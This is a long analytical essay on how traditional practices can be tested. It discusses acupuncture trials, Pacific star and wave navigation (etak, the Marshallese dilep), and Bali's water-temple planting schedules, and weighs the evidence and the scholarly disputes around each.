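Much recent research does not address these questions. *Acupuncture for Chronic Low Back Pain in Older Adults* (DeBar, Wellman and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 800 Americans aged 65 or older, meant to inform coverage decisions by Medicare. Medicare, the public insurer for that age group, has paid for acupuncture for chronic low back pain since 2020. One group had usual care, a second also had 8 to 15 sessions of acupuncture over 12 weeks, and a third had all of that plus four to six more sessions. After six months, the acupuncture groups had improved by 1.0 and 1.5 points more than the usual-care group on a disability questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, according to JUCM's *Acupuncture Helps Older Adults With Low Back Pain*.

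This is useful evidence about the package and suggests the benefit is small. But the researchers conclude that "acupuncture needling" produced the improvement. They had no sham group, so they could not separate the effect of the needling from that of a dozen appointments with an attentive practitioner. A 2026 review, *Acupuncture vs usual care for chronic low back pain*, excluded sham comparisons in order to focus on the choices patients actually face.

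Official advice can depend on which comparison a committee prefers. In 2016 NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, told doctors not to offer acupuncture for low back pain, partly because it did little better than sham acupuncture. In 2021 NICE said doctors could consider it for chronic primary pain, long-lasting pain that no other condition adequately explains.

### A working practice and a true theory

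Inferring that meridians exist because patients improve is a false endorsement. In the typical trial, patients who receive acupuncture improve by 30 points, and patients who receive a sham improve by 25. Whatever the sham omits accounts for only the remaining 5 points, which a theory about nerves could explain as well as a theory about qi.

The opposite mistake is to assume that acupuncture cannot help because nobody has found a meridian. Someone in chronic pain who refuses treatment for that reason may miss a real benefit. Vickers and colleagues think acupuncture is controversial largely because it comes from outside biomedicine. But some Western practitioners never relied on qi, so disproving its existence would not refute their claims.

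How serious that false dismissal would be depends on what the sham does. Patients may hurt less because they expect to, which is a worthwhile benefit even if acupuncture points don't exist. Or they may only report less pain out of kindness to the people who treated them, in which case they gain much less. Trials that compare acupuncture with no acupuncture cannot distinguish these effects, because every patient knows whether they got the needles.

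Talk of qi might even help patients by strengthening their expectations, whether or not the theory is true. The Trialists' data allow a rough test, because practitioners could explain the treatment and give advice in acupuncture's own terms in only some of the trials. Patients in those trials did no better than those in the other trials, though this estimate is also imprecise.

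## Pacific navigation: moving islands and the waves between atolls

Pacific navigators who sailed without compass or chart had their methods strictly tested on every voyage, because a canoe either reaches an island or misses it. Acupuncture is harder to test by its results, since a patient may report less pain out of kindness to the acupuncturist. Outsiders can see whether a navigator arrives, but they have found it harder to understand how. Navigators in the Caroline Islands describe islands that slide past a motionless canoe. Those in the Marshall Islands describe a line of waves that runs from one atoll to the next, which oceanographers have looked for but not found.

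### Accident or navigation

Andrew Sharp, a New Zealand historian, argued in *Ancient Voyagers in the Pacific* (1956) that nobody without instruments could make a deliberate return voyage across more than about 300 miles of open sea. A navigator can hold a heading by the stars, but Sharp thought that no navigator out of sight of land could tell how far a current was carrying him sideways. He concluded that people had reached the more remote islands by accident, when storms blew them off course or exiles set out with no known destination. *The Secrets of the Wave Pilots* (Tingley, 2016), a New York Times Magazine article, describes how Western scholars still doubted Pacific canoes and methods in the 1960s.

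On 1 May 1976 the *Hōkūleʻa*, a replica of a Polynesian double-hulled canoe, left Hawaii for Tahiti, more than 4,000 kilometres away. Its navigator was Mau Piailug, from the island of Satawal in the Carolines. He had no instruments and had never sailed the route. The crew of an escort vessel recorded the canoe's position but did not share it with him. The canoe reached Tahiti just over a month later.

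The voyage refuted Sharp's limit, because one success is enough to disprove a claim of impossibility. It did not show how often such voyages would succeed, since even a navigator who missed nineteen times in twenty would sometimes arrive. Piailug left the canoe in Tahiti and the crew sailed it home with instruments, so only the southward leg tested navigation without them. Sailors have made more such voyages since then. In November 2025, ten Hawaiians sailed 1,600 miles from the Cook Islands to New Zealand without even a compass, as Randall describes in *Yachting World*.

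The 1976 voyage also could not show that ancient Polynesians had done the same. The crew knew where Tahiti was, which the first settlers could not have known, and Piailug had learned his methods in Micronesia. Other studies gave better evidence about the past. In 1973 Michael Levison, Gerard Ward and John Webb published a computer simulation in which canoes had almost no chance of drifting to Hawaii from the rest of Polynesia. In 2007 Kenneth Collerson and Marshall Weisler traced the stone of an adze found in the Tuamotu Islands, near Tahiti, to the Hawaiian island of Kahoʻolawe. Someone had therefore carried the stone south, though one adze does not show that anyone sailed back to Hawaii.

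### From Puluwat to Tol

Navigators in the western Carolines keep track of a voyage with a system that most writers call *etak*. Goodenough (2011), in *Navigation in the Western Carolines*, spells it *yeták* and translates it as "drag". The system depends on a star compass that divides the horizon into 32 points. Polaris marks north, the upright Southern Cross marks south, and most of the other points are named for the rising or setting of a particular star. The navigator always imagines himself at the centre of this compass.

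Goodenough's example is a voyage from Puluwat to Tol, 160 miles away and almost due east. The navigator chooses a third island, Pisaras, as a reference. It lies north of the route, about 120 miles from each end, and he never sees it on the voyage.

1. At Puluwat, Pisaras lies in the north-east, under the point where Vega rises.
2. As the canoe sails east, the navigator thinks of it as still and of Pisaras as sliding back along the horizon. When Pisaras lies under the next star point, the rising of Cassiopeia, the first drag is over.
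3. Halfway through the voyage, after four drags, Pisaras lies due north, under Polaris.
4. After eight drags, Pisaras lies in the north-west, under the point where Vega sets, and the canoe should be at Tol.

Goodenough puts the drags at roughly 20 miles each. They cannot all be equal, because the direction of an island changes fastest when the canoe is closest to it. If Pisaras lies north of the midpoint and the star points are evenly spaced, the drags have the following lengths.

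| Drag | Pisaras slides from | To | Miles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vega rising | Cassiopeia rising | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | Cassiopeia rising | Ursa Major rising | 20 | 47 |
| 3 | Ursa Major rising | Ursa Minor rising | 17 | 64 |
| 4 | Ursa Minor rising | Polaris | 16 | 80 |
| 5 | Polaris | Ursa Minor setting | 16 | 96 |
| 6 | Ursa Minor setting | Ursa Major setting | 17 | 113 |
| 7 | Ursa Major setting | Cassiopeia setting | 20 | 133 |
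| 8 | Cassiopeia setting | Vega setting | 27 | 160 |

The points where the stars actually rise are not evenly spaced, though navigators teach them as if they were. At this latitude Vega rises about 51 degrees east of north and the main star of Cassiopeia about 33 degrees, so if drags were based on true positions, the first two would be 38 and 8 miles long. Goodenough thinks navigators probably avoid trouble at sea because experience, rather than the ideal compass, has shaped their sailing directions.

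The navigator judges when a drag has ended by estimating the canoe's speed and the time elapsed. At five miles an hour, a 17-mile drag takes nearly three and a half hours. If he misjudges his speed, he will also misjudge where Pisaras is, and he can't use Pisaras itself to correct the error.

Navigators can check their progress by other signs. Ideally, the first drag ends when the home island disappears, and the second ends at the farthest point where birds from the island feed at sea. The drags match these signs only roughly, since the palms of a low atoll drop out of sight after about 12 miles. Towards the end of the voyage, the same signs should appear in reverse order. If no birds appear when the navigator expects them, he knows he is off course. Navigators also read currents from the shapes of waves and ripples, which at least partly answers Sharp.

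### Why the islands move

Goodenough reports that imaginary reference islands serve as well as real ones in etak. On the long passage north to Guam and Saipan, where no real island is conveniently placed, navigators use "ghost islands". This doesn't fit two explanations of what a reference island such as Pisaras is for. German ethnographers thought it was a refuge in an emergency. Anyone who pictures etak on a chart is likely to assume that the island is used like a landmark in Western navigation. A Western navigator takes a landmark's bearing, draws a line from it on the chart, and locates the ship where that line crosses another bearing or the planned course. Pisaras can't be used this way because it is far below the horizon, so nobody can take a bearing on it.

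Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and a navigator in the Western tradition, began working on the problem in 1978. He writes in *Sailing the open ocean without instruments* that European and American researchers had kept interpreting the Micronesian system using the assumptions of their own system. He took the navigators' description at face value. They said that once they were out of sight of land, the canoe stood still while the islands ahead came towards it and the islands to the side slid by.

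His 1984 paper with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, "Why the islands move", argues that this picture makes the problem simpler. The navigator has to relate the canoe, the islands and the stars. The stars are so far away that their directions stay the same as the canoe travels, so the star compass is always centred on the canoe. On a chart with fixed islands, the canoe and the whole compass have to move together, whereas if the navigator treats the canoe as still, only the islands have to move.

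The two pictures give identical predictions. With evenly spaced star points, Pisaras is 80 miles north of the route. After *d* miles, it is still 80 miles north of the canoe and is 80 − *d* miles east of it. The tangent of its bearing, measured from north, is (80 − *d*)/80, whether the canoe has moved east or Pisaras has moved west. Someone who translated "Pisaras moves" as a claim that the island drifts across the sea would therefore dismiss a sound method. To avoid this mistake, a translator has to change the frame of reference for the whole description at once. Changing individual words would not help, because "Pisaras" and "Vega" already have exact counterparts.

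Carolinian navigators could also find outsiders' concepts hard to understand. In *We, the Navigators* (1972), David Lewis, who sailed with them, describes drawing star bearings from two islands to show that they crossed at a third. The navigator Beiong understood the drawing only after imagining himself on two voyages at once. In his system, bearings start from wherever he is, so bearings from two islands would require him to be in both places.

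Carolinians can also picture a layout as a whole. Goodenough describes a scheme called the trigger fish, in which four places form the head, tail and fins of a fish and a fifth is its backbone. One such fish is 650 miles long. Navigators seem to use different pictures for learning where islands are and for tracking a voyage.

Hutchins believes his account is adequate, but he never sailed with the navigators and says he "cannot be sure". He showed that the navigators' description makes sense and could work, which is a mechanism check. A learning check would have tested whether an outsider taught this way could keep track of a voyage.

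A successful landfall doesn't support everything that a Carolinian navigator learns. Students memorise the locations of particular creatures, such as a tan shark that moves lazily or a ray with a red spot behind its eyes. Nobody sails to find these creatures, and only a lost navigator hopes to meet one, so ordinary voyages provide no evidence about them. Navigators also predict storms from stars that rise just before dawn, a rule that a researcher could check against weather records without going to sea.

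### Waves around an atoll

In the Marshall Islands, farther east, navigators rely mainly on *swell*, the long, regular waves that distant winds send across the ocean. When swell reaches an atoll, some of it bends around the land and some bounces back. The navigators feel these changes in the boat's motion and say they can detect land from 40 kilometres away, about twice as far as they can see the palms.

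By 2005 few people still had this knowledge. Korent Joel, a ship's captain, had trained as a boy at Rongelap, where his grandfather pulled him, blindfolded, around the reef in a canoe. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb made the atoll uninhabitable, and Joel did not take the test that would have made him a recognised navigator. He and his younger cousin, Alson Kelen, wanted to revive the practice, and Joel asked for scientists who could explain the waves he knew by feel. Joseph Genz, then a doctoral student in anthropology, joined them. According to Tingley, Genz had to promise to document Kelen's training without learning wave piloting himself, which ruled out the most direct learning check.

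*Wave Navigation in the Marshall Islands* (Genz, Aucan and colleagues, 2009) reports the resulting study, and Joel and Kelen are among its authors. Genz spent 16 months on the fieldwork, which the team conducted in Marshallese on several atolls. The researchers interviewed navigators, recorded chants and stories, and sailed with Joel, who guided a yacht 220 kilometres between two atolls. They measured the waves with a floating buoy that recorded height, direction and frequency for 30 minutes at a time. For each pattern Joel detected, they placed the buoy under his direction at 1, 20 and 40 kilometres from shore. At 40 kilometres, he could no longer feel the pattern. They also used a satellite image, a computer model of how waves change near land, and 40 years of wave data.

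Tingley reports that Genz also tested Joel less formally during a trip in 2006, changing the yacht's course while Joel was asleep and then keeping him away from the GPS. Joel directed the boat towards land. This is encouraging, but it was a single trial. A random heading would fall within 30 degrees of the right one about one time in six, and Joel could presumably see the sky.

**Crossing waves behind an island.** The trade winds drive swell from the east. Navigators say it splits around an atoll and the two parts cross on the far side. They call the rough water there *nit in kōt*, a pit for bird fighting, after a cage with crossing bars. The satellite image showed this pattern west of Mejit, a small, isolated island, and navigators identified it as *nit in kōt*. In the model, a swell with one crest every ten seconds passed Mejit and produced crossing waves for tens of kilometres beyond it.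 Oceanographers already knew the pattern, but Genz and colleagues had found no earlier description of it so far from land.

The researchers couldn't reach Mejit by boat, so they used the buoy near Majuro and Arno, two neighbouring atolls. About 10 kilometres west of Majuro, where Joel recognised nit in kōt, everyone felt swells from two directions rock the boat equally. The buoy readings fitted this but were inconclusive because too many other swells were present. The confirmation therefore depends mainly on the image and the model of Mejit.

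East of an atoll, navigators look for swell that has bounced off it and piled up against the incoming waves. They name these patterns after two curved tools, a breadfruit-picking pole and a flying-fish lure. Oceanographers explain such patterns the same way, but the buoy detected no reflected waves. The reefs may absorb most of the swell, and what comes back could be too weak or irregular for a short series of measurements to detect. Huth's lecture slides, *The Art of Wayfinding 2*, describe reflections as small perturbations on the incoming swell.

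Some 40 kilometres south-east of Arno, Joel announced one of these patterns, and everyone on board felt a wave lift the stern and push the boat forward. They felt it several more times before they saw land. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Joel had told them what to expect, and they were travelling roughly with the swell, where larger waves occasionally push any boat forward.

Navigators and oceanographers also disagreed about how many swells there are. Navigators name four, one from each cardinal direction, while the wave data showed one dominant swell from the east all year and occasional swell from the south-west. Part of the difference is in naming. If an island bends an east swell so that it runs north, in Marshallese terms it is a north swell, while an oceanographer still calls it a refracted east swell. The concepts partially overlap, because navigators classify a wave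 by what it is doing now and oceanographers by where it came from. The wave data were also coarse. SPREP's *Marshall Islands Wave Hindcast* (2023) notes that global models do not resolve how these islands block and shadow waves.

### The backbone

The most important pattern is the *dilep*, or "backbone". Joel described it as a path between two islands, along which opposing swells meet and form a series of *booj*, or knots. A navigator leaves home on an approximate heading, finds the dilep of the destination and keeps the canoe balanced on it, which is the navigator's highest skill.

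During several voyages Joel said he was on one, but the researchers could not feel it, and at first neither could Kelen. On the way from Majuro to Aur, an atoll 100 kilometres to the north, Joel repeatedly described a rocking motion from east and west swells. At the same places, the buoy recorded only a swell from the east.

A 10-second swell in deep water has crests about 156 metres apart. Even if equal swells met from due east and due west, they would create north–south ridges every 78 metres wherever they overlapped, and nothing would distinguish the ridge that leads to Aur from thousands of others. Genz and colleagues could not explain why a special line should lie on the direct route between islands, or how lines to several islands could exist at once. They calculated that swells bending around an island from opposite sides would meet only a few hundred metres offshore, where a navigator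 can already see land.

According to Tingley, oceanographers told Genz that a wave road between islands made no sense, and he began to fear that the dilep was imaginary. Rejecting it on that ground could be a false dismissal, since Joel clearly attended to something and did find land. But his landfalls do not show that the road exists, because he once found land without it. On that voyage, to an island 200 kilometres to the west, a storm replaced the usual east swell with one from the west, and Joel could not find the dilep. He reversed the other signs in his mind, expected crossing waves on the island's eastern side instead of its western side, and felt them about 30 kilometres from land.

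### What the dilep might be

The simplest explanation is that the buoy did not detect the booj. Genz told Earnshaw, in *Scientists intrigued by Marshallese navigation*, that the instruments may not have been sensitive enough. This is plausible, because the researchers took only a few short readings on a long route. A better buoy might find a faint west swell, but that would not explain why the waves form one line and not thousands.

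The difficulty may also come from the words navigators use. *Resolving Ambivalence in Marshallese Navigation*, a later article by Genz, compares two experts from different schools of navigation who labeled the waves differently. Marshallese navigators teach with a *wapepe*, a lattice of sticks that represents swells. The same sticks can represent the waves around one island or a whole ocean with islands at its edges, though nineteenth-century visitors took such lattices for sea charts. George (2023), in *A Dynamic Pathway and Two Fences*, reports that Thomas Bokin of Ujae called one of the curved outer lines the *dilep*, as Joachim de Brum had in 1898. Isao Eknilang of Rongelap used the name for the straighter line down the middle.

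George thinks that both could be right. She learned from Kaveia, a navigator from Taumako in the Solomon Islands, who drew two curved "fences" of standing swell between a pair of islands, with a wavy line of crossing swells inside. The inner line moves towards one fence when the swell from the other side is stronger, and a navigator can follow any of the three lines. But Taumako is almost 2,000 kilometres from the Marshalls, and its navigators may be describing something else. The model is also hard to refute because it allows so many lines, but Kaveia made one definite claim, that a boat rolls heavily when it crosses a fence, and a motion sensor could record that.

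A third idea is that the dilep is a thinking aid, like a ghost island in the Carolines. Genz and colleagues suggest that a navigator might sense several swells and keep the boat at a constant angle to the place where they meet. Carolinian navigators do something similar when they steer by an alignment of peaks where two swells cross. But the Marshallese navigators insisted that following the dilep differed from steering by the angle of the swells. Like many skilled people, they could be wrong about how their skill works, but the researchers had no evidence of this.

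The physicist John Huth proposed a fourth answer after sailing to Aur in June 2015 with Genz and Gerbrant van Vledder, an oceanographer. Joel was ill, so Kelen piloted the canoe while the scientists followed in another boat. After a rough night, Kelen told them by radio where he thought he was, and he was right. The canoe then struggled to sail downwind, and the other boat towed it part of the way in.

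When Huth and van Vledder later plotted the route on a computer model of the waves, it ran at a right angle to the dominant east swell and bent where the swell bent. They guessed that the dilep might be the path a boat takes if the navigator keeps it side-on to the strongest swell, so that it rocks evenly. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Science and Tradition Are Resurrecting the Lost Art of Wave Piloting*, Huth says that the dilep "has more to do with the motion of the vessel" than with the swells. Joel's uncle had also described it as a bodily sensation, saying that it feels like diarrhoea.

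This explanation requires only one swell, which is all the buoy found. It also makes sense of Joel's statement that he could feel the dilep on a large ship, even on the way to Japan. And navigators would have to learn only one rule about how the boat should rock, instead of 561 separate roads between every pair of the 34 atolls and islands.

The evidence from the voyage is weak, however. Aur is due north of Majuro and the swell comes from the east, so almost any boat sailing from Majuro to Aur will be side-on to the swell. The bends in the route are better evidence, but a current could also produce them. Kelen also told the scientists that he had used the Southern Cross, so they cannot attribute his success to waves alone. Delta's *Navigating on the swell of the ocean* overstates the result in claiming that the researchers could now "detect on the computer" what they had been unable to feel,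 since they detected only an angle between a route and a swell.

Seasonal changes in the swell are also a problem for the rule. Genz and colleagues give the swell's average direction for different months, which lets us work out where a boat leaving Majuro would end up if it stayed side-on to the swell for 100 kilometres. Directions are in degrees clockwise from north.

| Months | Swell comes from | Side-on heading | Distance from Aur |
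|---|---|---|---|
| November–March | 49° | 319° | 70 km |
| April–June, October | 83° | 353° | 12 km |
| July–September | 113° | 23° | 40 km |

The rule works in June, when Huth sailed, but in winter it would take the boat far to the west. The atolls bend the swell, so real paths would differ from these straight lines, and navigators may correct for the season. Even so, the rule as Huth and van Vledder stated it cannot be the whole of the dilep, and it leaves out the knots Joel described. Before the voyage, Huth showed Joel a rough map of waves, and Joel ran a finger along a shaded region and said, "Di lep here."

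Van Vledder remained cautious. He told Earnshaw that he did not think the navigators were talking nonsense, and that the two sides might not yet "speak the same 'language'". Delta reported that he and Huth were working on a paper. The abstract for van Vledder's later talk, *Wave piloting in the Marshall Islands*, still lists issues that need explaining.

### A test that needs no translation

The readings imply different results if the boat moves sideways. If the dilep is a road, it has a location, and a navigator should notice leaving it. If it is a way of rocking, it depends mainly on the boat's angle to the swell and would feel much the same 15 kilometres away. To test this, researchers could seat a navigator below deck, with no view of the sky, while a skipper took the boat either to the line between two islands or well to one side of it. The navigator would then say whether the boat was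 on the dilep. Every position would need to be at least 40 kilometres from land, so that other signs could not help.

Someone guessing would get at least ten out of twelve answers right only about 2 percent of the time. A score that good would show that the dilep carries information about position, even if no oceanographer could say what it was. A score near chance would not prove the dilep useless, since it might still help a navigator hold a heading. A second set of trials could test that by varying the heading instead. Few people could take the test. George writes that Kaveia's training took about 20 years, and Joel died in 2017, according to a New York Times report quoted on Suzanne's Mom's Blog.

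A larger team went to sea with Kelen in August 2025. The University of Stirling's *Scientists join indigenous Pacific sailors to investigate centuries-old skill of wave piloting* lists researchers from four universities, who sailed on a trimaran with two Marshallese experts. ExplorersWeb's *Understanding How Marshall Islanders Find Their Way at Sea* reports that the team spent 40 hours at sea and recorded eye movements, heart rates and brain activity. Every half hour, everyone on board marked on a map where they thought they were and noted where the waves came from. Hugo Spiers, a neuroscientist who helped lead the work, found it "extremely hard" to tell where he was.

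Those maps could show whether the Marshallese sailors located themselves better than the scientists did, and by how much. They would not show how much the dilep helped, because the sailors could also use wind, stars and their sense of time. Kelen told The New York Times (*Voyage Into the Art of Finding One's Way at Sea*, 2025) that he prefers to leave after sunset, when it is like navigating with his eyes closed. The team planned to publish in the summer of 2026, but searches of PubMed and the news in December 2026 found no paper reporting the results.

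## Bali's water temples: knowledge held in ritual

Marshallese navigators could tell scientists when they felt the dilep, but rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali made no such claim for scientists to test. They planted on dates agreed at temples as part of yearly ceremonies for the goddess of a crater lake, and the useful knowledge was in those dates. When the government imposed its own planting schedule in the 1970s, officials saw the old calendar as religion, so they could discard it without rejecting any statement about farming.

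### How farmers set a planting date

Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces irrigated with river water carried by canals. Farmers who share a source of water form a *subak*, an association of 50 to 400 members, often from several villages. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017) describes how temples link these associations. An *Ulun Swi* temple serves several subaks fed by the same spring or weir, a low dam that turns river water into a canal. A *Masceti* temple unites a dozen or so subaks along one stretch of river. The highest temple, Pura Ulun Danu Batur, stands beside the crater lake. Subak members bring offerings there every year and receive guidance on when to start planting. The subaks' elected heads then settle the schedule at meetings in the lower temples.

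Stephen Lansing, the anthropologist whose work made the temples famous, says that farmers make the decisions and priests perform the rituals, though many accounts say that priests set the schedule.

The planting date matters because farmers risk both water shortages and pests. Rice needs the most water at the start, when dry fields have to soak, so the river may run short if everyone plants together. If farmers plant at different times, insects, rats and diseases can move from harvested fields to growing ones all year. Leaving a large area empty at once starves the pests. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) reports that pests destroy about 1 percent of the crop when farmers harvest together and can destroy more than 50 percent when they grow rice continually.

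Lansing and Miller reduce the problem to a game between an upstream farmer and a downstream farmer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full harvest is 100. The downstream farmer loses 40 to water shortage if they plant at the same time, and each farmer loses 30 to pests if they plant at different times.

| Choice | Upstream | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant apart | 70 | 70 | 140 |
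| Plant together | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Plant together, upstream farmer passes on water | 85 | 75 | 160 |

The upstream farmer wants both farmers to plant at the same time, but the downstream farmer would rather plant at different times. If the upstream farmer gives up some water, both do better planting at the same time than at different times. This could explain why farmers at the top of a river, who could take all the water they want, share it. In the game, worse pests could also increase the combined harvest. If each farmer lost 50 to pests, the downstream farmer would agree to plant at the same time without any extra water.

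In 1998, researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were the worse problem. Farmers at the upper end of a subak were about evenly divided, while those in the middle and at the lower end nearly all said water. In three pairs of neighbouring subaks, the upstream subaks worried more about pests and the downstream ones about water, as the game predicts. Lansing and Miller also found that the heads of upstream subaks were more willing to synchronise when they feared pests.

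By the 1990s, farmers could talk about the trade-off, but they had just lived through a pest crisis, so the survey cannot show whether earlier generations thought about pests when they chose planting dates. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* (Ludwig and Poliseli, 2018) notes that Lansing says relatively little about how the Balinese explain the mechanism. Mark Poffenberger and Mary Zurbuchen, who studied Balinese farming in the 1970s, wrote that *staggered* planting had traditionally controlled insects. They may have meant that blocks of fields took turns to lie empty, which would fit Lansing's account, or they may have meant something that contradicts it.

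### The new rice

The Green Revolution was an international effort to increase harvests with new crop varieties, fertilisers and pesticides. Indonesia, which was importing rice, joined it eagerly. By 1977 farmers had planted the new varieties on 70 percent of the terraces in south-central Bali. The law required two or three crops a year, so farmers replanted as soon as they had harvested, whatever their neighbours were doing. Ceremonies continued in the temples, but the rites in the fields no longer matched the growth of the rice.

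*The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, a teaching case by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, reports that harvests rose sharply at first but gives no figure for the gain. Then pests and diseases spread. The brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect, attacked the first new variety, IR-8. Farmers switched to IR-36, which resisted the planthopper but not the tungro virus. A fungus then attacked its replacement, PB-50. Lansing and Miller report that output dropped dramatically between 1982 and 1985 and that losses approached 100 percent in some areas. Farmers remember the time as *poso*, meaning hunger and harvest failure.

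It is unclear how soon the trouble followed the change of schedule. The best-known description of the crisis, "chaos in the water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations", appears in a 1985 report from the regency of Tabanan, according to a passage from Lansing quoted by Ludwig and Poliseli. Lansing and Miller place such reports "soon after" the new rules, and IWMI's *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a reprinted newspaper article from 1994, reports that production was plummeting by the mid-1970s. If the worst losses came about ten years after farmers gave up the temple dates, other causes had more time to contribute.

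Farmers asked to return to the temple schedule. Officials attributed the request to religious conservatism, according to SBE Nuggets' *Balinese Water Temples Withstand the Tests of Time and Technology*, a page from the US National Science Foundation, which funded Lansing's research. An American irrigation engineer told Lansing, "These people don't need a high priest, they need a hydrologist!"

The Asian Development Bank, whose consultants had advised the government, at first paid little attention when Lansing explained what the temples did. The blog post *Ritual as Feedback in Bali* reports that the Bank later found high technology and bureaucratic solutions counterproductive, and the 1994 article says that the Bank admitted its error. The admission is credible because a lender has little reason to invent a failure of its own. But the Bank was judging a whole project, which had changed the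 seeds, chemicals, canals and planting dates together.

### A river valley in a computer

Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model in the late 1980s to find out what the planting dates contributed. It covered 172 subaks in the valleys of two rivers, the Oos and the Petanu. For each simulated month, the program calculated how much rain fell, how much water reached each subak, how fast the rice grew, and how pests multiplied and spread to neighbouring fields. It then calculated each subak's harvest.

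They first checked the model against two harvests from 1989. They entered the actual rainfall and the schedule each subak had followed, then compared the predicted yields with the measured ones. The correlation was about 0.90.

Next they kept the weather fixed and changed only the schedules. Water ran short when all 172 subaks planted together, and pests did the most damage when each subak chose its own dates. The real temple arrangement, with 14 groups of subaks each following its own schedule, did best of the seven systems they compared. IWMI reports that this held for both traditional and Green Revolution rice, a comparison Bali's history could not provide.

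A third experiment removed the temples. Every subak began with a random schedule. After each simulated year, it compared its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and, if any had done better, copied the schedule of the best. Within ten years the schedules stopped changing. Blocks of neighbouring subaks now planted together, and the average harvest had risen from 4.9 to 8.6 tonnes per hectare. Wei and colleagues write that the map of these blocks looked strikingly like the map of the real temple groups.

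Copying could produce blocks of neighbours with the same dates even if pests did not matter, so Lansing and Miller reported a further test that varied how much harm pests did in the model. When pests did little harm, only small patches of fields coordinated. When pests were as harmful as they are today, large blocks appeared along the rivers. In the model, at least, pests caused the large blocks.

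### Why this is weaker than a field trial

A simulation works out the consequences of its builders' assumptions. Lansing and Kremer assumed that pests multiply when rice is available, spread to nearby fields and die back when fields are empty. Under those rules, continual planting at random dates was bound to do badly. The simulation estimated how badly, and showed that blocks of intermediate size could balance pest control against water use. Checking whether real planthoppers behave this way requires sampling them in the fields.

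The match with real harvests is reassuring, but it is a weaker test than it seems because the model also contained the maximum yield of each kind of rice. Suppose half the subaks grow a variety that averages 4 tonnes and half grow one that averages 8, with a standard deviation of 1 tonne within each half. A program given only the variety each subak had planted would achieve a correlation of 0.89 without simulating pests. The real varieties may have differed less, but we cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the pest calculations were right. The test also used the schedules of 1989, whereas the model's direst prediction is for a valley where every subak plants at random.

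The resemblance between the two maps has a similar weakness, because a process that could have produced the temple groups may not be the one that did. An engineer or a king who knew the valley might have drawn similar blocks, since canals and ridges determine which fields share water. Brooks and colleagues point out that the models assume subaks and synchronised planting already exist, so they cannot explain where either came from.

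The result also depends on the details of the model. Marco Janssen re-examined the original model in *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006) and found that the subaks' ability to organise themselves was sensitive to how pests behave and how farmers make decisions. A 2012 note from the Santa Fe Institute nevertheless quotes Lansing as saying of the simulations that "it is almost impossible not to grow a water temple system".

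In a field trial, researchers could draw lots among the 14 groups, assign seven to keep the temple dates and seven to plant continually, and give them all the same seeds and chemicals. If every group on temple dates had a better harvest than every group planting continually, chance alone would produce that result only once in 3,432 draws. Pests crossing between groups would blur the comparison, and few farmers would agree to risk half their crop. These are good reasons to use a model, but they do not make its results stronger.

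When Lansing and Kremer demonstrated the program at the Batur temple, the high priest and the irrigation project's officials found it useful. They told the scientists to check its results with the farmers and the regional irrigation offices. The officials also wanted the program installed in their own offices because they thought it was too technical for farmers.

### Did the schedule really control the pests?

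The anthropologist Andrew Vayda argued in 2009 that Lansing had looked for evidence of one explanation and excluded others from the start. Hauser-Schäublin (2012) summarises his case in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*. The two main insect pests after the Green Revolution, the brown planthopper and the green leafhopper, had been much less of a threat before it, so the old calendar may never have had to control them. The new rice varieties were vulnerable to pests, and insecticides killed the wasps and other predators that eat planthoppers. Either change could have caused outbreaks even if farmers had kept the temple dates.

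The recovery is no easier to interpret. In 1986 Indonesia banned 57 insecticides from rice fields, largely because they were killing the planthopper's natural enemies. If pests declined after that, the ban and the return to coordinated planting could both have contributed.

Vayda and another critic, Daniel Falvo, also had field evidence from neighbouring Java. A study there found more of the useful wasps where farmers planted at different times, and found planthoppers spreading from those areas into synchronised ones. This suggests that empty fields can starve the predators along with the pests.

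Lansing and Thérèse de Vet replied to the critics in 2012. They accepted that insecticides had killed predators, but reported that when they counted insects on Bali in the 1990s, they found significantly fewer of all the rice pests in subaks that left their fields empty together. They rejected another unfavourable study because its plots were only 10 metres square, far too small to starve an insect that can fly to the next plot. They also cited research from Java in which synchronised planting worked over 10 to 100 hectares, but poorly over thousands of hectares with a long gap between crops, because predators then recovered too late.

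Those counts are the best direct evidence for the schedule. They don't show how much of the crisis was due to scheduling, because nobody randomly assigned subaks to planting schedules, and those that planted together may also have differed from the others in the chemicals they used. The Java research supports Lansing's case only up to a certain size of block. The Manuaba weir on the Petanu, for example, waters 350 hectares, which ten subaks plant to a common plan. That area is larger than the blocks where synchronised planting worked on Java but smaller than those where it failed.

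Lansing and de Vet also answered Vayda by quoting colonial officers who had seen mice and rats invade the fields. Hauser-Schäublin objects that this doesn't address Vayda's claim, which was that two kinds of insect were less of a threat in the past, not that the old fields were free of pests.

### Kings and canals

Historians of Bali instead dispute Lansing's claim that farmers organised irrigation from below and kings had little to do with it. Schulte Nordholt (2010), in *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management*, drew on archives and long fieldwork in the former kingdom of Mengwi and concluded that large-scale irrigation there had depended largely on the ruling dynasty. Hauser-Schäublin argues that rival lords were represented in the Batur temple itself and competed for supremacy there.

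Lansing and de Vet answered with colonial reports that described farmers building and repairing canals on their own initiative and kings mainly collecting taxes. They argued that Batur was not under direct royal control, unlike Besakih, Bali's other great mountain temple. They also noted that the word "subak" goes back to eleventh-century inscriptions.

Hauser-Schäublin agrees that the word is old, but writes that its age does not show that the organisation stayed the same for 900 years. She accuses Lansing and de Vet of choosing their sources to fit the theory. She says, for instance, that they dismissed written chronicles as unreliable and then relied on a poem to show that lords had not managed irrigation. She adds that their reply did not address this charge. Both sides may be right about different kingdoms or periods, since a lord could build a dam and leave its daily management to farmers.

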